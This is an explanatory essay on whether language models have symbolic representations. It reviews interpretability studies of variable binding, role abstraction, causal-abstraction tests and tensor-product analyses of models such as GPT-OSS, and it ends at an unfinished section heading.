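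They are right that one successful network would not be an answer, but the classical theory cannot guarantee systematicity either. A reasonable start would be a training method that made gaps very unlikely, where a gap means that a network can handle one combination but not its variants. Behavioural tests could help to establish this, because researchers could train hundreds of networks by the same method and count how many have gaps. If almost none did, we would have good reason to think that the training explains their systematicity, though we would still want to know how. Woydt and colleagues similarly say that a method that reliably produced compositional abilities would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism, whereas a single network would not. Lake and Baroni's method does not yet meet this standard. The perfect score came from the best of ten runs, and Goodale and Mascarenhas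 found gaps even in a network reputed to be perfectly systematic.

Vegner and colleagues think the basic mistake is to confuse systematic behaviour with systematic representations, which Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing for. Passing a behavioural test is evidence of systematic representations only if the test can't be passed without them. For example, psychologists once tested whether animals understand sameness by showing them two identical shapes and having them choose between another identical pair and a mismatched one. Some animals passed by responding to how much variety there was in each pair, without comparing the relations between the shapes.

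Neural networks can mislead researchers in a similar way. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that learned to give directions from records of taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well, which suggested that it had learned the map. But when researchers forced it to take a detour, it found far fewer valid routes, and its answers implied roads that do not exist. The researchers exposed the problem as Goodale and Mascarenhas did with the disc task, by changing the situation in a way that a system with the right representation could still handle.

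A network's failures can be misleading too, because it may contain a systematic representation that it does not use. Similarly, a child who doesn't look for a hidden toy may know that it is there but have lost interest. In a 2024 experiment that Vegner and colleagues cite, a transformer failed on tasks that required new combinations of the hidden quantities that determined the right answers, even though researchers could decode those quantities from its activations. When the researchers added a component that took the decoded quantities as its input, the system could solve the new tasks.

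## How language models bind variables to values

Binding is the step that records which filler occupies which role, or which value a variable has. A network can represent the right items in its activations without recording how they are related. For example, finding both John and Mary in a model's vectors with a probe doesn't show whether the model represents who loves whom.

Binding is a crucial test of whether a network has symbols, because a role in a symbol system has to accept any filler. When a programmer writes x = 5, the computer stores 5 at the address for x, and the instruction that later fetches the value of x would work the same way if the value were 7. A network that needed a separate connection for every pairing of a variable with a value would be no better than the list of unstructured sentences that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against. Since each new text can pair any name with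 any value, researchers look for these pairings in the activations, not the weights.

### A transformer that learned to follow assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on short programs. Each line gives a variable either a number or the value of another variable, and the last line asks for the value of one of them. A shortened example is:

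```
b = 8
m = 3
q = b
d = m
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z gets its value from q, q gets its from b, and b is 8. The lines for m and d are distractors. The real programs had 16 assignments, and the model had to follow one to four of them to reach the answer. Wu and colleagues made long distractor chains common so that the model could not succeed just by finding the longest chain.

The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights. Its training went through three phases. In the first 800 steps it learned only that the answer should be a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, because it had learned to give the number on the first line or, less often, the second. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Much later its accuracy rose above 99.9%, whatever the length of the chain. Five more training runs with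 different random seeds followed the same pattern.

To trace how the trained model finds the answer, Wu and colleagues ran it on a second program that differed only in the starting number, such as b = 5. They then copied individual vectors from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 8 to 5, the vector at that position was carrying the value. When the answer is not near the top of the program, the value moves roughly like this:

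1. The vector at the "8" in b = 8 holds the number 8 and the name b.
2. Attention heads in layers 6 and 7 copy the 8 to the "b" in q = b.
3. Heads in layers 7 to 9 copy it to the "q" in z = q, and then to the "z" in the question.
4. Heads in layer 11 copy it to the colon, where the model predicts the answer.

One head in layer 8 takes part in two steps along the chain, which suggests that the model represents the value similarly at each step.

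The names and numbers occupy different parts of these vectors. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that carry the number and 26 that carry the name of the variable on the left of the line. Replacing only the number directions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and replacing only the name directions did so 87% of the time. The vector at "8" therefore works like a memory location with b as its address and 8 as its contents, and the model can look up the value of b by name at a later token.

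The mechanism also generalises. Wu and colleagues trained another model on programs that left out a tenth of the possible pairings of variables and numbers, and it did about as well on programs that included them. The original model was trained on chains of at most four steps, but it remained accurate on chains of up to 13, provided the answer was not on the first two lines. A model with 12 layers cannot copy a value 13 times at one step per layer, so it must shorten long chains in some way that this account leaves out. Even in four-step programs, Wu and colleagues could trace the value only part of the way along the chain.

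The model kept using the shortcut from the second phase. When the answer was on the first line, it usually copied the number directly to the colon in an early layer. Its accuracy on such programs fell sharply when they had fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. The model's near-perfect score on the original test came from both a general mechanism and this shortcut, which a behavioural test on programs of the usual length would not have revealed.

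Wu and colleagues also trained probes to read the values of all the variables from the vector at the end of each line. The best probe got only 31% of the assigned values right. They suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs for the answer. This can't be true of the assignment lines, because a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. When the model processes "d = m", it has no information yet about which variable the question will ask for, so it cannot treat that line as a distractor. The probes more likely failed because the bindings are spread over many positions, so no single vector contains them all.

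### Identifiers that link a person to a country

Wu and colleagues' model learned a single artificial task. The evidence that models trained on ordinary text also bind names to values starts with *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). Feng and Steinhardt told language models, in separate sentences, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and that Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. They then asked which city each person lives in.

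Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks the words that belong together with a shared binding identifier. Alice and France get one identifier, and Bob and Thailand get another. When the question mentions Bob, the model finds the country whose identifier matches his. The identifier is a vector, b, which the model adds to its vector for the country:

vector at "France" = France + b₁

vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + b₂

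If this is right, adding b₂ − b₁ to the first vector and subtracting it from the second will exchange the identifiers without changing the countries. The model should then answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob lives in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference from 500 samples and made the change in a version of LLaMA with 30 billion weights. They measured how often the model still gave the original answers, after correcting for its general preference for some answers over others:

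| Change to the vectors | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' identifiers | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's identifiers | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Make both changes with random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

Exchanging both gave especially good evidence, because two large changes to the activations cancelled out, as they should if all that matters is whether the identifiers match.

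Addition works here because the transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. It adds b₁ to the vector for Alice and, at another position, to the vector for France, so it never has to combine all four words in one sum. In the earlier example, adding the vectors for John, Mary and their roles together gave the same total whoever loved whom.

The identifiers are distinct from locations in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two countries' vectors in effect swapped places, the model's answers hardly changed. Unlike the addresses in a computer, which are either the same or different, identifiers can be mixed, and the mixtures also work as identifiers. When two identifiers are close together, the model confuses them and gets about half its answers right.

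Identifiers from one task often work in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the identifiers from texts about three people and three countries, which reduced the model to guessing, and then added identifiers from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 71% with identifiers from a task about coloured shapes and 80% with those from a task about fruit, compared with 88% with the original task's identifiers. In a task where the attributes were several tokens long, accuracy was only 47%, still above the 33% expected by chance. Every sufficiently large model they tested from two families used binding identifiers. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different binding mechanism.

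In 2024, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt built on this work to develop propositional probes. According to Wu and colleagues, these probes rely on a part of the activation space in which the vectors for two words are similar if the words belong together. A researcher can use them to read off a whole proposition, such as that Alice lives in France, whereas an ordinary probe would find only "Alice" and "France". The bindings stayed fairly accurate even when bias or an adversarial attack led the model to give an answer that did not fit the text, so in those cases the model had represented the right pairing but did not use it in its answer.

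### Finding one item in a long list

Feng and Steinhardt's texts mentioned only two or three people. According to what became the standard view, a model answers such questions by working out the position of the relevant pair, for example second, and retrieving the answer from the pair in that position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights and found that they rely only partly on this method in longer lists.

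One of their examples is a text in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, with a question about what Tim loves. A second text has the same people and things in a different arrangement: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. Its question is what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the vector at the end of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it in the same place in the first. The new answer depends on what the vector contains:

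- If it contains the position of the pair, which is second, the model should answer "jam".
- If it contains the person in the question, Ann, the model should answer "ale".
- If it contains a pointer to the answer, "pie", the model should answer "pie".

The models used all three methods. In lists of 20 pairs or groups, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The models relied more there on the other two methods, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call lexical and reflexive.

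A transformer needs the reflexive method, though it seems redundant, to answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" In "Ann loves pie", the model reaches "Ann" before "pie", so the vector at "Ann" cannot record what she loves. The model therefore can't find Ann by searching for a person marked with "pie". It has to use "pie" to get a pointer to Ann, then use the pointer to retrieve her name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector contained a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. They changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text does not mention. The model did not answer "cod" when they transferred the vector from just before retrieval, but it did when they transferred the vector from one layer later. The earlier vector evidently contained something that the model could use only if the right word was in the text, as we would expect of a pointer.

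Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three methods in a simple mathematical model and compared its predictions with the language model's probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined model scored about 0.95. A model that used only exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every item in the list as equally likely.

These results revise Feng and Steinhardt's account but don't refute it. The identifier they describe depends on a pair's place in the order, not its exact location in the text, so it is compatible with retrieval by position. But the position signal becomes less precise as the list grows, and the model tends to confuse an item with its neighbours. A conventional computer program can retrieve the tenth item in a list as reliably as the first, but a system with overlapping role vectors should make such mistakes when it holds many bindings at once.

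### From words to abstract roles and back

A symbol system also has to represent a role apart from any particular filler. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this in Llama3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. They gave it two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. With ordinary words, a problem might be:

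```
cup    stone   cup
lake   door    lake
moon   tree    ?
```

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "moon". If the examples had been "stone cup cup" and "door lake lake", the pattern would have been ABB and the answer "tree". Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on familiar associations between them. The model was right 95% of the time.

They found three kinds of attention head that work in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the third word of each example with the first two. If it matches the first, they mark it as an A, and if it matches the second, as a B. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use these marks to predict whether the next item should be an A or a B. Finally, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the last line and produce it as the answer.

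To show that the middle heads predict a role and not a word, Yang and colleagues compared an ABA problem ending "moon tree" with an ABB problem ending "tree moon". The answer to both is "moon". They then transferred the output of the symbolic induction heads from the second problem to the first. If these heads had predicted the word "moon", the answer should have stayed the same. If they had predicted role B, it should have changed to "tree", which is the B in the first problem. The transfer moved the model towards answering "tree".

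When Yang and colleagues also disabled the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all of them were disabled. This is good evidence that the model needs the identified heads for the task. But the roles were not completely abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still carried some information about the particular words.

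To investigate why such mechanisms develop, Li and Webb (2026, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*) trained much smaller transformers on a similar task. They replaced the average vector for role A with the one for role B, or the reverse, and measured how often the model then gave the answer that the other pattern required. The model almost never did so after training on 200 examples, but always did after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the rate was 5% when the training data followed two patterns and 95% when it followed ten.

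Li and Webb also trained models on data in which some words appeared only as A and others only as B. When every word was restricted in this way, the models still did well on new problems of the same kind, but the intervention that exchanges the roles had almost no effect. Models with a small vocabulary failed when tested with the words in the opposite roles, so they had apparently learned which words go with which role. But models with larger vocabularies passed this test, so a model may learn the rule in a way that the intervention does not detect.

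The network's design mattered less than the data. A plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although nobody yet knows how it represents the roles. If varied experience reliably leads networks to represent roles separately from their fillers, that would be part of the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. But Li and Webb reproduced only the first of the three kinds of head. Their transformers applied the rule by rotating the vector so that the right word moved into the part that determines the output. This is similar to how a single multiplication exchanged the lover and the beloved in the tensor product example.

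### Computation that ignores content, and knowledge that interferes

The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes content-specific from content-independent computation. A step from "lightning" to "thunder" is content-specific, because it depends on what the two representations are about and would be useless for most other pairs. The step from "S₁ and S₂" to "S₁" is content-independent, because it is the same whatever the two sentences mean. Classical theories hold that content-independent steps are central to thought, and critics of language models suspect that the models perform only content-specific ones.

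The binding mechanisms are mostly content-independent. The same attention heads can retrieve a 3 or an 8, and the same identifiers can link people to countries or colours to shapes. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a 13-billion-weight LLaMA model, in which nine attention heads and one other component retrieved the values of variables across several arithmetic tasks. If the model had learned each task separately, we would not expect the tasks to rely on the same few components.

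The independence is incomplete, however. Yang and colleagues suggest that the traces of particular words in the role vectors could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. Geonhee Kim and colleagues (2025) found a related problem with syllogisms, arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". They identified a circuit, a small set of connected components, that carries information from the premises to the conclusion largely regardless of the subject. But other attention heads, which encode knowledge of the world, interfere with this circuit and can bias the model towards a conclusion that sounds true but doesn't follow from the premises.

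This mistake shows that researchers cannot predict what a model will do just by finding a content-independent mechanism. They also have to find out what else affects the answer, and how strongly. The mistake does not show that the model lacks symbols, because people make the same kind of mistake.

### Roles, predicates and logical words

These experiments provide better evidence for role-filler independence than for the other five language-like properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list. Feng and Steinhardt changed which person a country was paired with without changing the country, and Yang and colleagues changed a role while keeping the same words. Both results come closer to demonstrating role-filler independence directly than any behavioural test does. But most of the tasks use short lists or artificial sequences, and the pretrained models date from 2023 and 2024, so it is not clear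 that the same mechanisms operate when a current model processes a novel or a legal contract.

The evidence for predicate-argument structure is partial. A shared identifier shows that two words belong together, but not which word has which role. This is not a problem for Alice and France, since only Alice can live in France. But John and Mary would share the same identifier in both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the model would need something else to represent who loves whom. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tasks also avoid this problem, because the items for different roles always come from separate sets, such as people and foods.

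Wu and colleagues' programs do require the distinction, because "q = b" and "b = q" contain the same two variables in opposite roles. But the programs have only one relation, so we can't tell from them whether the model has a separate constituent for it. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study that goes a little further by identifying attention heads in a transformer that retrieve a function's arguments, though again on an artificial task. A more direct test would use a text in which John loves Mary and Mary fears John. If researchers could swap the model's representations of loving and fearing without affecting its representations of the people, and could separately swap the people without affecting the relations, they would have strong evidence that the model has predicates and arguments.

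None of the binding experiments tests whether a model has symbols for logical operators such as "not", "or" and "if". A model could keep a perfect record of who loves whom without them. Researchers have begun to study logic separately, in the work on syllogisms and in *A Implies B* (2024), which analyzes the circuits language models use to reason with propositions. But a circuit that gives the right conclusions might still treat each form of argument as a separate pattern. To show that a model has a symbol for "or", researchers would need to find a state that recurs whichever two sentences the word joins, then show that replacing it with the state for "and" changes the model's conclusions to those that follow from "and".

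## Implementing a symbol system or only resembling one

Language models can bind names to values, but they tend to confuse neighbouring items in long lists, and their knowledge of the world can bias their logical reasoning. They may be running a symbolic program that sometimes fails, or doing something else that a symbolic program describes fairly well. How Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma applies to neural networks depends on which of these is true.

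### Exact, approximate and outside descriptions

A network implements a symbolic algorithm if its internal states correspond to the algorithm's states and affect one another as the algorithm specifies. An ordinary computer implements its programs in this sense, so a programmer can predict what it will do next from the program alone.

A network approximates an algorithm if it matches the algorithm closely but imperfectly. In 1988, Paul Smolensky took the view that the mind approximates a symbol system in this way, and he compared symbolic theories with Newtonian mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a billiard ball very accurately but fail for the particles that make up the ball, which obey quantum mechanics. Smolensky thought that symbolic rules are similarly a good approximation of thought, while the exact laws describe the activations of individual nodes. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure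 of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this view limitivism. Limitivism holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, such as unlimited training or the absence of noise, but do not reach that limit in practice.

A symbolic description can also fit a system's behaviour when nothing inside the system corresponds to it. Dennett gives the example of a chess program described as thinking it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program explicitly represents that rule.

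If systematic networks implement symbol systems exactly, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that connectionism only explains how a brain could realise the classical theory. If symbolic descriptions fit only the networks' behaviour and not their internal workings, connectionists can leave symbols out of their theory, but they still have to explain why thought is systematic. A network that approximated a symbol system would have structured representations and processes to a degree. This is awkward for the dilemma, because one of its premises is that a network either has them or lacks them. Symbols would explain most of what such a network did, but explaining the rest would require describing its activations.

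A classical theorist could reply that every physical machine is imperfect. A stray particle can flip a bit in a laptop's memory, and nobody concludes that the laptop merely approximates its programs. The reply is good if the network's errors are rare and random, because we can then treat them as breakdowns. It is much weaker if the errors follow a pattern that the symbolic theory cannot predict.

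Griffiths and colleagues expect current networks to fall somewhere between implementing symbols and making them unnecessary. They point out that researchers need a philosophical account of when one system implements another.

### Swapping states to test an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer such an account. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation between their states under which changes to the network have the same effects as the matching changes to the algorithm:

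translation of (network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

One of their examples is an algorithm that takes four digits, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two digits are equal and whether the last two are equal, and it answers "yes" if both checks have the same result. A slightly simplified version of their network has four nodes in its first layer:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

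h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The later layers compute the absolute difference between h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. An output of 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no". To translate, we read the first pair of digits as equal when h₁ and h₂ are the same, and unequal otherwise. We read the second pair from h₃ and h₄ in the same way.

Now run the network on 1101 and on 1011, and then run it on 1101 again with h₁ and h₂ copied from the other run:

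| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 0, 0 (equal) | 0, 1 (unequal) | 1 (no) |
| 1011 | 1, 0 (unequal) | 0, 0 (equal) | 1 (no) |
| 1101 with h₁ and h₂ from 1011 | 1, 0 (unequal) | 0, 1 (unequal) | 0 (yes) |

The algorithm predicts the "yes" in the last row because both checks now have the same result. The swap cannot have transferred this answer from an earlier run, because the network answered "no" both times before. If the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction after every swap of this kind, the network implements the algorithm.

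The test can distinguish between algorithms that behave identically. Another algorithm, which compares the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth, gives the same answer for all sixteen inputs because both algorithms in effect check whether the number of 1s is even. But the network turns both 0011 and 1111 into four zeros in its first layer. The first and third digits are unequal in 0011 and equal in 1111, so no later state of the network can encode the result of comparing them. The network therefore does not implement the second algorithm, even though their answers always match.

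### Rocks, walls and untrained networks

According to Geiger and colleagues, early accounts of implementation required only a mapping under which changes in the physical system mirror steps in the computation. Hilary Putnam, who had proposed an account of this kind in 1967, later argued that such accounts are trivial, because even a rock would implement any simple machine. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four different states as it warms in the sun. If we define A as the rock's first or third state and B as its second or fourth, the rock goes through A, B, A and B. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules would match the program.

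Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it has parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the right way. The mapping for the rock only relabels what happened and does not specify what the rock would have done if the machine had started in B. The rock fails the swapping test, which makes this requirement precise.

For real networks, the test needs an extra step that can make it trivial again. A trained network may spread a variable over many nodes, so researchers cannot simply pick out h₁ and h₂. Instead, they map the whole activation vector to new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm that solves it.

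The proof's most important assumptions are that no layer loses any information about the input and that every layer has states that lead to each possible output. Large language models probably come close to meeting both, whereas the four-digit network doesn't, because it treats 00 and 11 alike. Under these assumptions, the vector in any layer identifies the input, so a complicated enough mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. It can compute the values of the algorithm's variables for that input and, after a swap, supply a vector that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires.

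Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They gave language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Models with random weights could not do the task, but with a flexible non-linear mapping, swaps in these models matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time. The mapping also worked on the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

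The non-linear result is a modern version of Putnam's argument, since in both cases the person who constructs the mapping supplies the computation. Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened, so we can reject it by asking what would have happened under other conditions. Sutter and colleagues' mapping is harder to reject because it correctly predicts what happens after a swap, so it meets the causal requirement.

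In a different test, the researchers trained the mapping on sentences with one set of names and applied it to sentences with another. Its accuracy was low. If the mapping had found the network's own record of the order of the names, its accuracy should not have depended on which names were used.

### Do simpler mappings solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate or stretch the space of activations but cannot carry out a complicated algorithm. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment with the largest model, linear mappings became more successful during training, roughly in step with the model's ability. The non-linear mapping succeeded almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, so its success was uninformative.

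But some networks encode information non-linearly. A researcher who allows only linear mappings might therefore miss an algorithm that the network really implements, while one who allows any mapping will find any algorithm in any network. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between. They also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear mappings can learn part of the task themselves.

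*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear mapping can mislead even when it does very little computation. Suppose a model records whether a subject is singular (−1) or plural (+1) and uses this to choose between "is" and "are". It also records gender, as −2 for masculine and +2 for feminine, but nothing later in the model uses the gender value. A linear mapping can define a new coordinate, halfway between the two directions, that depends on the sum of the two values. For "the man" the sum is −2 − 1 = −3, and for "the woman" it is 2 − 1 = 1.

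If a researcher copies this coordinate from "the woman" to "the man", the sum rises by 4. Since the coordinate lies halfway between gender and number, each rises by 2. The value for number goes from −1 to +1, so the model writes "are". The swap has connected two directions that don't affect each other when the model runs normally, so the result could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural.

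Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. They found examples in real models doing verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the swapping test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

Geiger and colleagues recommend approaching these questions through generalisation and prediction. This is sensible, since a mapping fitted to one set of cases should predict the effects of swaps in others. The failure with new names shows how useful this test can be. But the test would not expose every parasite feature, because the gender direction would also work for new nouns. Researchers also need to check that the supposed cause has its effect without any intervention. In this example the check is easy, because replacing "man" with "woman" in the text never makes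 the model write "are".

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Another way to limit the mapping is to specify in advance how the symbols should appear in the vectors. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Paul Smolensky introduced a method that does this with tensor products, multiplying each filler by its role. They used it on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues extends the method to transformers and large language models.

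The researchers first decide which fillers and roles each input contains. For the list Q M Z, the fillers are the letters and the roles might be first, second and third. They then fit an equation to the network's vectors:

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Training finds a vector for each filler and each role, and values for the constants W and b, so that the equation's results are as close as possible to the vectors the network computes. W and b are included in case the network has rotated, stretched or shifted the tensor product. The researchers then replace the network's own vectors with the ones from the equation. If the rest of the network still gives the right answers, the equation has captured the information that the rest of the network uses.

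McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They trained each of four network designs ten times on each task. The best roles gave a letter's position from both ends of the list, such as second from the left and third from the right. With these roles, average accuracy after the substitution was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3% in the other.

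They next studied the full stop at the end of a sentence in seven language models, since its vector can carry information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. The decoder perfectly reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", both from the models' own vectors and from vectors produced by the equation. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar.

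These experiments do not show that the language models use the structure, because the decoder was a new network. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of changing English sentences, such as turning them into questions. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem with the equation's vectors, leaving only those for the instructions and fixed wording unchanged. Before the replacement, GPT-OSS had solved 76% of the syllogisms and at least 94% of the problems in each other task. Its accuracy on each task then fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on average.

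This is an impressive result, but the researchers' own program worked out the roles used in the equation. The best roles described each word's place in the problem, such as "adjective that modifies the object" or "second letter in the list assigned to x". Identifying the list assigned to x is a large part of understanding a short program. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they describe the structure of the vectors and not how the network produces them.

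### Editing one part of a structure

A tensor product is a sum, so it should be possible to change one part of it by subtraction and addition. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the equation's vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the expected answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some of the results were:

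| Edit | Expected answer given |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Exchange the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Change which variable a Python function receives | 96% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the tall editor" | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

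For example, GPT-OSS normally answers −14 to the problem −2 + 3 × −4. Changing the 3 to an 8 inside the model should change the answer to −34, and when the researchers made edits of this kind, the model nearly always gave the expected answer.

The researchers edited every vector, across layers and words, that should change according to their equation. When they edited only the vectors at the word itself, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. The model seems to store the identity of a word mainly at that word's position and to spread information about structure more widely.

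If the equation is accurate, editing all the relevant vectors turns them into something close to what the model would have computed for the other sentence, so we should expect the model to give the other sentence's answer. The edits show that the difference between the two sets of vectors is regular, because the researchers can predict it from one word and two roles, regardless of the rest of the sentence. They do not show which operations in the model respond to the roles, or whether the same operation handles every filler.

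### Could the equation fit anything?

McCoy and colleagues have several replies to the suspicion, raised by the non-linear result, that a good fit is easy to get. The equation is very restrictive. If the roles are positions from the left, for instance, replacing a Q at the start of a list with a V must change the vector by the same amount whether the rest of the list is "M Z" or just "S". Most functions a network could compute do not have this property. The researchers also fitted the equation to the network's vectors, without training it to make the edits succeed, whereas the mappings in the swapping experiments were trained on the outcomes of swaps.

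The choice of roles also mattered a great deal. When every letter had the same role, so that the equation recorded which letters were present but not their order, it failed on all the list tasks. It succeeded only when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which does not depend on their original order. A scheme with 729 roles, which labelled each letter by its neighbours, did worse than the 21 roles based on position from both ends, so having more roles to adjust did not guarantee success. In GPT-OSS, edits that respected a sentence's grammar worked, while edits that respected only its word order mostly failed.

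The most important control tested whether the network represents "C in third place" as a combination of C and third place or as a single unit. McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the equation. For example, the fitting data included C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. If the network gave this pair an unrelated vector, the equation could not predict it. The best strategy would then be to place the letters in familiar pairs and guess the order of the rest. With three letters left to order, the guess would be right 1 time in 6 (3 × 2 × 1).

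The equation did much better than this for nearly all the networks. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and a transformer that interleaved letters. To check the method, the researchers also applied it to networks whose internal structure they already knew. It predicted the missing pairs when those networks combined roles and fillers systematically and failed when they did not.

No pairs had been withheld when the networks themselves were trained. The control therefore shows that the networks' vectors are regular, but not that the networks can handle combinations they have never encountered. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop regular vectors only for familiar combinations, and illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word. Its vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is reportedly close to its vector for "queen". But if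 "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have placed its vector there. A network that is regular only for familiar combinations could use the same parts to represent John loving Mary and Mary loving John, yet fail to represent other combinations that were missing from its training.

### What the classicist and the connectionist can claim

A classical theorist can take the 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues as confirming the dilemma. Vegner and colleagues point out that a model with systematic behaviour but no systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. But McCoy and colleagues found structured representations in networks that do well on symbolic tasks. The classicist can also attribute the networks' imperfect scores to noise, just as she attributes human reasoning errors to limited memory and attention.

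A connectionist can reply that this is not the kind of structure Fodor required, since he denied that tensor products have classical constituents. The networks also learned the structure through training, without built-in symbols. McCoy and colleagues argue that the structure is only approximate, so they reject both the view that networks implement symbol systems and the view that we can do without symbols.

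McCoy and colleagues argue that the model only approximates a symbol system, partly because the edits worked 90.3% of the time on average, and a true symbol system should respond correctly every time. This is weak evidence, because some of the failures may come from errors in the fitted equation rather than from the model. Their more interesting argument is that, for complicated sentences, the decoder that reconstructed text from the full stop did better with the equation's vectors than with the model's own, which it had been trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96% with the equation's vectors and 71% with the model's. They infer that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of a structure that the equation realises exactly.

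Another possible explanation is that a full stop's vector carries information besides the sentence's structure, such as topic and tone, because it also has to help the model predict what comes next. The equation leaves this information out, which could make decoding easier even if the model recorded the structure perfectly. To decide between these explanations, researchers could remove the other information from the original vectors and see whether the decoder's accuracy rises.

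On balance, the study supports non-classical structure. It provides good evidence that the vectors have meaningful parts that recur in different combinations, at least in short, artificial problems. It does not establish that the parts are physically present. The strongest hint that they are is that words stay largely in their own positions in GPT-OSS, but their roles do not. The result could still count in favour of a classical system on Aydede's broader definition, which requires only that the parts be recoverable and that operations depend on them, but researchers would still have to find those operations.

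The study also leaves open whether the networks implement a tensor product system or only approximate one. McCoy and colleagues allow that the departures from exact structure could be noise, but they suspect the departures help networks combine rules with fuzzier, statistical knowledge. The pattern of errors should help settle this. If failed edits were scattered at random, a classicist could fairly call them breakdowns. If they clustered where two roles have similar vectors, or where the expected answer conflicts with what the model has learned about the world, we would need the network's own laws to predict them, and Smolensky's comparison with Newtonian mechanics would be apt.

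## Written text as the symbol system that language models use

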